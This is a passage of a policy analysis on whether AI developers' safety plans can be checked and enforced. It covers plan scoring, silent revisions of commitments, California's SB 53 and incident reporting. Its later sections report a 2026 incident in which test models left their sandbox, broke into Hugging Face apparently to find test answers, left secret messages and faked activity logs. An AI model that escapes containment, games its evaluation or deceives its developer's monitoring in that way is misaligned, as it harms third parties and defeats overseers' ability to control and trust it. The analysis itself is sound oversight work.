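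Statements of opinion get more protection than statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. Anthropic's statement about its future progress is partly an opinion. If the company had internal forecasts that strongly contradicted the statement and did not disclose them, investors might have a claim.

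Securities law can also push a company to admit things a safety plan gives it reasons to deny. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure" under the old version to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Reaching a threshold could have forced the company to slow down. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. In a registration statement, by contrast, omitting a threshold the company has reached may cost it more than disclosing it.

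But securities law protects investors, and only from misleading information. If a company openly told investors that it planned to ignore its safety plan, they would have no false statement to sue over, but the company would still be liable under SB 53 once it broke the plan. Investors may also not care about a skipped test unless it threatens the share price. And a company that sells no shares to the public has no registration statement that could be misleading.

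State legislators could still borrow the personal certification requirement from securities law. Since 2002, the chief executives and chief financial officers of American public companies have had to certify their companies' financial reports, and they risk prison if they knowingly certify a false one. SB 53 does not require any individual to certify that a developer followed its plan. An executive who had to sign such a statement before each release would have a strong reason to ask whether the outside team had completed its 200 hours.

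## Are the plans published so far specific enough, and stable enough, to check?

Most published plans are too vague for outsiders to check in full, and developers revise them often. Researchers have measured how specific the plans are and how much they change. Almost every company does badly, although the measurements have weaknesses.

### How specific the plans are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the plans that twelve companies published after the 2024 Seoul summit. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. They based their 65 criteria on practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance.

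A plan could score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion. A company that never mentioned the subject got 0, one that gave sparse details got 25, and one that covered it well with minor gaps got 75. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. They published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so readers can see the basis for each one.

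Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. Cohere was last with 8.

| Part of the plan | Median score | Highest score | Score if a company copied the best provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
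| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column gives the score of an imaginary plan that copies, for each criterion, the best provision in any of the twelve. Its overall score is three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by adopting each other's best provisions. The gap is widest in governance, where AI companies can imitate the risk officers and audit departments that banks and nuclear plants have long had. It is narrowest in risk analysis, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods for AI. Sixteen of the 65 best provisions came from outside the five leading developers, but a company with weaker models can make ambitious promises more easily because it is less likely to have to carry them out.

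In several of the weakest areas, an outsider would need a number to check the plan. No company scored above 10 percent for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for people trying to get past its filters. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not state what probability of such harm it would tolerate. A developer that accepts a 1 percent chance a year and one that accepts a one-in-a-million chance could both use the same definition.

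Companies also did badly at planning for risks they had not already listed. Nine of the twelve scored 0, and the other three scored no more than 10. The median score for safeguards against a model escaping its developer's control was 6 percent, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

Companies keep discretion that weakens many of their remaining promises. At OpenAI, company leaders make the final decision and can act without the advisory group that reviews safety evidence. Several companies also tie their safeguards to what rivals do. The version of Anthropic's plan that Stelling and colleagues scored let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor had released an equally dangerous model without them. To check a decision under that clause, a reader would have to assess the competitor's model as well as Anthropic's.

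Outsiders cannot always check a threshold, even when it is numerical. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a generation's worth of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If a generation took 25 weeks in 2024, the threshold would be five weeks. This is specific, but only OpenAI knows when its researchers began and finished each generation.

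### What these scores leave out

The scores, whose median is 18 percent, are better evidence of how far AI companies are from the practice of older industries than of how much of a typical plan readers can check. Some of the criteria concern matters such as workplace culture, and Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational.

The scores also measure whether a company made a commitment, not whether the commitment was good. A developer can earn credit for a clear capability threshold that is far too high, or for a promise it doesn't keep. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its plan to share evaluation results. Other companies may do more than they put in writing, and they would score too low.

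Raters also disagree. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the AI Lab Watch project gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. AI Lab Watch considered much more than the plans, which probably explains most of the difference. SaferAI also helped G42 write the plan that ranked third, a conflict of interest the authors disclose.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers a later check, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies, and their grades for safety plans cover the same four parts. Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute found that the leading companies had published fuller plans as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who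 decides. For example, it could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives.

These grades average the judgements of experts who chose their own weights. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D− for safety plans even though neither had published one, and the institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation. The grades therefore reflect what a plan contains less closely than the SaferAI scores do, but both support the same conclusion.

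Checking a plan also requires evidence about the company's tests, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found little of it. The index covers much more than safety, including training data and energy use. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to the scoring, since Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the criteria changed between the two editions, and the set of companies changed too.

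The findings on testing matter more than the average for judging whether plans can be checked. Companies usually published results for dangerous abilities but explained little about their methods, often too little for anyone else to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much of its test material had also been in the model's training data. A model that has already seen the answers to a biology test may look more dangerous than it is, and one that has seen the questions in a test of whether it refuses harmful requests may look safer than it is.

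### Measuring what changes between versions

Six of the twelve companies have replaced their plans since SaferAI scored them, so a reader also needs to know what has changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how much a reader can learn about the changes from the company's own explanation, such as a changelog or an announcement. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of the twelve companies' plans that could be found. Seven companies had published at least two versions, and the study traces 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions from those companies.

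A change counts as material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how firm the wording is, what the company discloses or what happens as a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, while correcting a spelling mistake is not. Zhu then sorted the material changes by what someone would learn from the company's explanation alone:

- **Announced:** the reader would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Meta used to promise not to release a model that reached its "high" risk level. In April 2026 it changed this to release with safeguards, and its changelog says so.
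- **Partly announced:** the reader would learn which commitment or group of commitments had changed, but not how. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that accelerates AI research used to give a doubling of the rate of progress as an example. The company removed the figure and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.
- **Silent:** the reader would not learn of the change at all. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing its models. In the next version it left outside testing to its own discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this.

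Zhu calculates two silent revision rates from these counts:

*strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes*

*lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes*

A company gets full credit for a partly announced change under the lenient rate and none under the strict rate, so the difference between the two rates is the share of changes that the company only partly announced.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

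Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In version 2.2, from May 2025, the company still promised to pause training if a new model matched the abilities of one that needed a higher level of security than Anthropic had in place. Training would stay paused until the company had added that security.

Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic will delay development and release as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry.

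Anthropic's old promise depended on its model's abilities and its own security, which an auditor could examine, while the new one depends on what the company believes about its rivals' unreleased work. An auditor could check whether Anthropic wrote down its reasons, but would have trouble showing that the belief was wrong.

Zhu counted 69 commitments in Version 2.2. Anthropic kept nine without material change, strengthened four, and weakened, removed or relocated the other 56. It also added 26, bringing the total to 86 material changes. In its announcement, Anthropic fully identified 28 of these changes, partly identified 31, and did not mention the other 27.

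*strict rate = (27 + 31) ÷ 86 = 67 percent*

*lenient rate = 27 ÷ 86 = 31 percent*

Anthropic's announcement was by far the longest explanation in the study, at more than 14,000 words, and the company used much of it to explain why it had loosened its commitments. Stelling and colleagues cite it as an example of a company explaining a revision openly. That is fair for the pause commitment, but the announcement did not disclose that Anthropic no longer promised to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

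Anthropic said it changed the policy because it wanted commitments it could realistically keep on its own under current conditions. It preferred to do this before its models reached the levels where the old promises would have been hardest to meet. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky's concern that the old thresholds pressured staff to find models safe also supports the change. A looser rule that a company follows may do more good than a strict one it would reinterpret rather than obey.

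Critics answer that a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing is expensive. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and it wants Anthropic to restore its commitment.

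Competition is a plausible reason for giving up a unilateral pause, since Anthropic could lose its position by stopping alone without slowing anyone else. It is a poor reason for dropping the list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards, because the list would have taken little effort to keep and its value did not depend on whether other companies kept one.

Anthropic had also revised its pause commitment earlier. In its 2023 policy, the company committed to pause whenever its ability to build models got ahead of its safety procedures. In October 2024 it replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", using temporary measures if necessary. Zhu found no mention of that change in the company's changelog or announcement.

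### Results for all the companies

Eight of the twelve pairs came with some explanation from the company. The other four were all from xAI, which published none, so no rate can be calculated for them.

| Revision | Material changes | Words in the explanation | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 4,710 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 14,274 | 67% | 31% |
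| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 1,971 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 863 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 358 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 1,353 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 291 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 2,139 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | | 64% | 30% |

Writing more did not reliably raise the strict rate. Google DeepMind wrote 358 words and had the lowest strict rate, because it listed individual changes. Across the eight revisions, companies that listed more separate items tended to have lower rates, though eight cases are too few to be sure of the pattern.

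Across all twelve pairs, companies weakened, removed or relocated 230 of the 306 existing commitments that they materially changed, or 75 percent. The 230 include 54 commitments that became stronger in one way and weaker in another, which count as weakened under Zhu's rules. If those 54 are excluded from both totals, the share is 70 percent.

The 75 percent figure also leaves out 173 new commitments. If they are included, weakenings make up about 48 percent of all material changes. New commitments may be trivial or important, and Zhu does not weigh them, so the study cannot show whether the plans became weaker overall. But when a company materially changed an existing commitment, it was about three times as likely to weaken it as to strengthen it.

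Companies were also less open about weakening a promise than about strengthening one. Under the strict rate, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Under the lenient rate, the figures were 33 and 30 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Companies were about as likely to mention the subject of a weakened commitment as that of a strengthened one, but they were less likely to say that a commitment had become weaker than that it had become stronger. Microsoft, for example, used to promise a discussion every six months about how to improve its plan. It changed this to every twelve months and wrote in its changelog that it was "adjusting" the schedule.

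Zhu calculates that a gap as large as the one between 70 and 52 percent would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. That probably overstates the evidence, because the test treats every change as independent, but changes in the same revision share one explanation, usually from the same few people. The gap appeared in seven of the eight revisions, though in Anthropic's version 3.0 it was only 77 against 75 percent, with just four strengthenings to compare.

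Leaving an edit out of a changelog does not prove that a company meant to hide it, and Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. The people who write the changelog may describe the new features they worked on and overlook smaller edits. Either way, the omission has much the same effect on someone trying to hold the company to its plan.

### How reliable the coding is

Zhu was the only person who classified the changes. A Claude model, made by Anthropic, helped with the first pass and then repeated the task three times. Zhu settled the disputed cases, and two other Claude models classified a sample of 50 commitments. The models' classifications closely matched Zhu's on which changes were material, but much less closely on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly.

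The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by luck:

*alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)*

When choosing between announced, partly announced and silent, each of the two models disagreed with Zhu in about 24 percent of cases. Chance would have produced disagreement in about 60 percent, so alpha is roughly 1 − 0.24 ÷ 0.60, or 0.6, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Models from one family may also make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent people. An independent human check would be especially welcome because the study includes Anthropic's own plans.

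The finding that companies do not fully identify most of their changes is fairly solid. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, this strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. The share of changes that companies never mention at all, the lenient rate, is much less certain, because it fell from 53 to 30 percent.

Counting a plan's sections instead of its individual commitments, and treating a section as announced if any change in it was announced, lowers the rates to 49 and 20 percent. Nobody has yet measured these rates in another industry, so there is no way to tell whether AI companies are unusual.

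### Why precise promises are the ones to watch

Several of the most specific commitments that Stelling and colleagues scored have since disappeared. Anthropic was the only company to get 100 percent for specifying how often it would test its models. It had promised a full assessment whenever six months of improvements had built up or a model was notably better at risk-relevant tasks. It defined "notably better" as a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which also counts improvements in algorithms. Naver, a South Korean company, got 90 percent for aiming to test every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold.

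Both companies dropped these triggers in 2026. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, but it announced this schedule without stating that it had removed the fourfold trigger. If its effective computing power rose fourfold in two months, the old rule could have required an assessment then, while the new schedule alone would let Anthropic wait. Naver stated that it had replaced its trigger with assessments before and after launch.

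xAI did something similar in June 2026. It removed the rule that a model must lie less than half the time on the MASK honesty test, which Gallagher had accused it of breaking. In its place is a promise to judge whether each risk is acceptable, with a margin of safety but no number.

A company that drops a number from its plan is accountable for less, though there can be good reasons to drop one. A fourfold increase in computing, for example, may turn out to be a bad guide to danger. A plan that never contained any numbers may be stable only because it was too vague to constrain anyone.

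### Anthropic's separate document for the law

Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written to comply with SB 53, on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect. Gallagher argues that this gives the company two sets of rules, a detailed policy that the state cannot enforce and a thin, discretionary one that it can. In her account, the compliance document defines levels of risk but does not tie them to binding safeguards.

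If she is right, Anthropic could drop the pause from its better-known policy without changing the plan that California enforces. Stelling and colleagues give her some support. They could have scored either document and chose the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive. The highest score in their study therefore went to a document that may have no force under SB 53.

There is a reasonable case for keeping two documents, because a company that could be fined for missing any goal it published might publish fewer goals. The compliance document also uses the European term "systemic risk", which suggests Anthropic wrote it with more than one set of rules in mind. But if every developer moves its strongest promises into a second document, only the weaker ones will be legally enforceable. OpenAI also published a companion document, its Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026.

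Anthropic had revised the compliance document three times by 24 July 2026, changing at least one of the risk levels each time. The document includes a changelog, but Zhu found that Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from the site where it publishes the document. Readers can see what Anthropic says it changed but cannot compare the texts. Someone accusing the company of breaking its plan in April 2026, for example, would need a saved copy of version 1.1, the March version that applied then. The Attorney General could demand a copy, but journalists and researchers could not.

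### Explaining a change or listing it

California and the European Union both regulate how developers revise their plans. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a "material modification", which the law does not define, must publish the new plan and a justification within 30 days. Signatories to the European Code of Practice must assess their plans at least every twelve months. Each update must include a changelog explaining how and why the plan changed, and signatories must give the update to the AI Office within five business days.

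Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker. If the invented company cut the outside attacks on its filters before release from the promised 200 hours to 50, it would list the change and say that it makes the commitment weaker.

| Rule | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| California: a justification | "We have updated our testing requirements because automated tools now find weaknesses faster." |
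| EU Code: how and why the plan changed | "We have revised the length of outside testing because automated tools now find weaknesses faster." |
| Zhu's proposal: a list of changes | "Outside attacks before release: reduced from 200 hours to 50. Weaker." |

The first two statements would probably satisfy the rules, and both could be true, but readers would not learn from either that three-quarters of the testing has been cut. In California, they could find out by comparing the new plan with a copy of the old one, but they would have to know to look, and a typical plan contains dozens of commitments. In Europe, the changelog goes to the AI Office, which already receives every update and could make the comparison itself.

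California's SB 53 has not visibly improved matters so far. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions published before the law took effect and 67 percent for the five published afterwards. This is weak evidence about the law's effect, because there are so few revisions and some are by companies that SB 53 may not cover.

xAI's most recent revision raises a more direct question. On 30 June 2026 the company published a new version with 44 material changes by Zhu's count, 24 of which weakened its commitments. Zhu could find no explanation of any kind. If SB 53 covers this plan, and any of those changes amounts to a material modification, xAI should have published a justification by 30 July. It may have published one that Zhu missed, or it may argue that changes to individual commitments did not materially modify the plan as a whole.

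The 30-day period also leaves room for dispute over which version of a plan applies before a change is published. The invented company could change its plan on 1 March, release a model on 2 March after 50 hours of attacks, and publish the new plan on 31 March. The state could argue that the published promise of 200 hours still applied on the day of release. The company would reply that it had already changed the plan and published the change in time. A rule that changes take effect only once the developer publishes them would prevent this dispute.

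Anthropic already does more than either set of rules requires for some of its revisions. It has published marked-up copies, or redlines, for five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision in the study. The redline for version 3.1 shows all five material changes from 3.0, while the written explanations fully identified only three.

A redline shows every edit but does not separate the important ones from the rest or show whether an edit strengthens or weakens a commitment. That works for a small revision. But version 3.0 left only nine of 69 commitments intact, so a redline would have been nearly as hard to read as the two policies side by side, and a list of changes would have been more useful. The company would write that list, however, and might describe a weakened promise as "clarified". Readers need the redline or the old text to catch this,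 so a list and a redline work best together.

Neither would stop a company from weakening its plan. Meta weakened its plan openly, announcing that it would release models it had once promised to hold back. Gallagher's complaint that the laws don't prevent such changes would still apply if every company listed all of its changes. A list would at least let critics and legislators object to a change without first having to discover it.

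The simplest improvement would be to require developers to date and number every version and keep the old ones online. In early 2025, Meta replaced its plan with one that covered a narrower range of models but had the same version number. With a complete archive, anyone could produce a redline and a list of changes, even if the company published neither.

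## Do incident reports show when a plan has failed?

A developer can follow a precise plan exactly and still cause serious harm if its safeguards don't work. Incident reports can reveal such failures to people outside the company. California, New York and Illinois require these reports, but mostly for events that have killed or injured someone. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and a California official said that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in.

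### What an incident adds to a plan

The invented company from the first section put filters on its model, and an outside team attacked them for 200 hours without getting through. Suppose a customer gets past the filters three months after release and obtains instructions the filters should have blocked. The company kept every promise in its plan, so an auditor would find no violation. But the incident shows that 200 hours of attacks was too weak a test, which nobody could have learned from the plan itself.

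Another incident might show that a company skipped a step in its plan, or that the danger came from somewhere the plan did not cover. To tell these cases apart, an outsider needs to know which safeguards were running, whether they worked as the plan described, and what staff did at the first sign of trouble. This information also matters for later legislation. Ziosi and colleagues argue that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

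Reports of near misses are especially useful because near misses happen more often than disasters. Suppose a developer's models escape their test environments 20 times a year, and each escape has a 1 in 200 chance of causing major harm. The chance of major harm in any year is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10 percent. If the developer reports only major harm, the state will wait about ten years on average for its first report, but if it reports every escape, the state will have about 20 reports after one year and can ask why the escapes keep happening.

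### What developers have to report

SB 53, in AGORA's copy, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events, and New York and Illinois use the same definition:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
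- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category covers events that have not yet hurt anyone. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, these laws would not require the developer to report the theft unless it led to death, injury or catastrophic damage.

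| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the normal report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
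| Duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

When the deadline starts matters as well as how long it is. A developer in California could investigate for three weeks, conclude that its model had deceived it, and argue that it discovered the incident only then. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so waiting for certainty does not extend the deadline.

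The 24-hour rule requires a developer to warn an authority suited to the danger, such as the police, when "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk. The event must therefore already fit one of the four categories. If a developer loses control of a model that has not yet injured anyone but is about to, the rule applies only if the model also used deception of the required kind.

The reports can be very short. On California's reporting form, developers give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York's form covers the same items. A developer does not have to name the safeguard in its plan that should have prevented the incident, or say whether that safeguard was working.

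Incident reports sent to California's Office of Emergency Services are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without company names. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is only required to review reports from developers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

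In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, internal-only research model. The models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the internal model carried out most of the breach.

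The incident is evidence about the test environment, which did not contain the models, and about the monitoring that should have caught them leaving. It doesn't show that the filters that normally stop OpenAI's models from carrying out cyberattacks fail, because OpenAI had switched them off to measure the models' full ability.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

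### Whether any of the four categories applied

Only California's law was in force at the time, but the other two laws share its definition and would have raised the same questions. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined that definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that the law arguably did not require a report.

The category for stolen or altered weights requires death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either, so it would not apply even if the models had copied a frontier model's weights.

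**A catastrophic risk that materialises.** The attack resembled two kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But the definition also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena read this category as requiring actual harm on that scale, and the attack did far less damage. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of SB 53 that lost equity is not property damage under the bill, so a fall in Hugging Face's market value would not have counted.

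The incident does not fit the loss-of-control category because nobody was hurt. Most people would still say OpenAI had lost control of its models, since it did not intend them to leave the test environment and did not know they were attacking anyone.

**Deception** was the only category that might realistically have applied, and each part of it is open to argument. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing or had just used every available means to finish the task. In late August the research group METR reported that the models had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks very much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring.

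Commentators disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED reads it as applying to the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading, because the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking on a set task, not to see whether models would deceive the company or attack a real business.

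Arnold and Llerena thought the last part, whether the incident demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", was the hardest to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential for harm to some degree, and this attack fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. But the law's test is risk rather than harm. Two models had chosen their own target and attacked a real company without instructions, which is some evidence of what a more capable model might do. SB 53 also does not specify a baseline for measuring the increase in risk, so a developer and a regulator could choose different baselines and reach opposite answers.

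The state took the narrower view. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that legislators had not meant the law to cover every cyberattack linked to an AI developer. METR published its findings about the faked logs 16 days after the hearing, and they strengthen the case for reporting. The state's conclusion is still defensible, because a court could accept that the models had deceived OpenAI and still find no material increase in catastrophic risk.

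Anthropic and Meta disclosed within weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, and in September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. In July, shortly before Meta's disclosure, KQED had warned that developers who had disclosed nothing, including Meta, might still have had incidents.

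The state's first annual summary could therefore omit the best-known AI incident of 2026. A legislator who read that developers had reported no critical safety incidents might conclude that their plans were working.

### What outsiders still needed to know

Even if OpenAI had filed a report, it could have satisfied the law with a sentence or two on why the incident qualified and a description like this: "July 2026. Models under internal evaluation left their test environment, concealed their activity from staff and gained access to another company's systems." Arnold and Llerena list many questions that such a report would leave unanswered, and OpenAI answered some of them voluntarily in August.

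| Subject | What outsiders needed to know in July | What they had learned by late August |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | How OpenAI found the breach, and how long that took | Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI knew its models were behind it |
| Earlier warnings | Whether similar events should have alerted OpenAI | Staff had seen models reach the internet without permission in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June |
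| Response | How quickly OpenAI contained the models and warned those affected | OpenAI had worked with Hugging Face and contacted law enforcement; its models had also entered systems belonging to users of other services |
| Restart | When testing would resume, and with what new safeguards | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold |

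The warnings are the most useful of these for judging the company's plan. According to Axios, staff on duty investigated the June alert and decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI later conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting flaws in their environment, so a better test environment would fix only part of the problem.

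A broader reporting rule might have helped here. If the June alert had counted as an incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by 30 June under New York's 72-hour deadline and by 12 July under California's 15-day deadline. Many of the key events took place between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so under the shorter deadline officials would have received a notice a week before those events began. Even if state officials had done nothing with it, somebody at OpenAI would have had to write it, and a more senior person might then have reconsidered the decision to continue.

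OpenAI also controlled how much outsiders could check. It asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to analyse only a limited period of the incident. Fortune gives that period as 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local has it starting on 26 June. Both versions exclude the warnings in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, although the answers would show whether its plan had failed.

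### The dispute over "Critical"

Several experts believed the models had reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI's safety plan calls for a halt to development. One way to reach it is to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Another, according to Nolan, is to devise and carry out a new attack strategy against a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold, because they had worked independently over a weekend and tried different lines of attack. Doubt about whether the flaws were severe enough does not affect the test for a new attack strategy, where the dispute would be over whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether the strategy was new. Nobody had given the models even the general goal of attacking Hugging Face, so in that respect they went beyond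 what the threshold requires.

Nathan Calvin of Encode asked publicly whether OpenAI disputed the Critical designation, and the company did not say. A spokesperson called the attack "an unprecedented incident" and said that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing a review.

In August, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached a critical cybersecurity threshold, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger controls. So the company was willing to apply its highest level. The announcement did not establish whether the models in the July attack had already reached that level.

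The classification can also affect whether a developer must report an incident. If OpenAI had agreed that the models were Critical, it would have had trouble arguing that their deception showed no material increase in catastrophic risk. A developer therefore has a legal reason to delay classifying a model after an incident. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring every incident report to state the model's risk level before the incident and the date by which the developer will reassess it.

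### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it began supporting only after the governor signed it. OpenAI was the first major AI developer to request changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

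OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. Calvin welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers, and it helps for them to hear it from OpenAI.

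Others suspected that the new rules would mainly burden OpenAI's competitors. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura argued that the cost of staff, monitoring technology and internal reviews could form a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI had made a similar argument a year earlier, when it warned Governor Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". It now says its own new safeguards have brought great cost and delay to its research.

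The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies much more to monitoring than to reporting. Watching every training run takes engineers and computing power, while a short report takes a few hours. California could require reports from everyone who trains a frontier model, but monitoring only from large frontier developers. A start-up would then avoid most of the cost, and OpenAI's richest rivals could afford the monitoring as easily as OpenAI can. Kimura himself thought the rules might help OpenAI and still be necessary.

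A more serious weakness is that OpenAI's definition is narrow. It would include the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the warnings in May, when models reached the internet without permission. Monitoring alone also wouldn't inform anyone outside the company, so legislators would have to require companies to report the incidents it finds.

### How much more developers should report

Arnold and Llerena would require a report when an event is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. They suggest covering unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would require a report, but so could events that involve neither.

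| Event | SB 53 now | OpenAI's definition | Arnold and Llerena's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model breaks into simulated networks, as its test asks | No | Probably not | Only if the result is surprising |
| A model reaches the internet without permission | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
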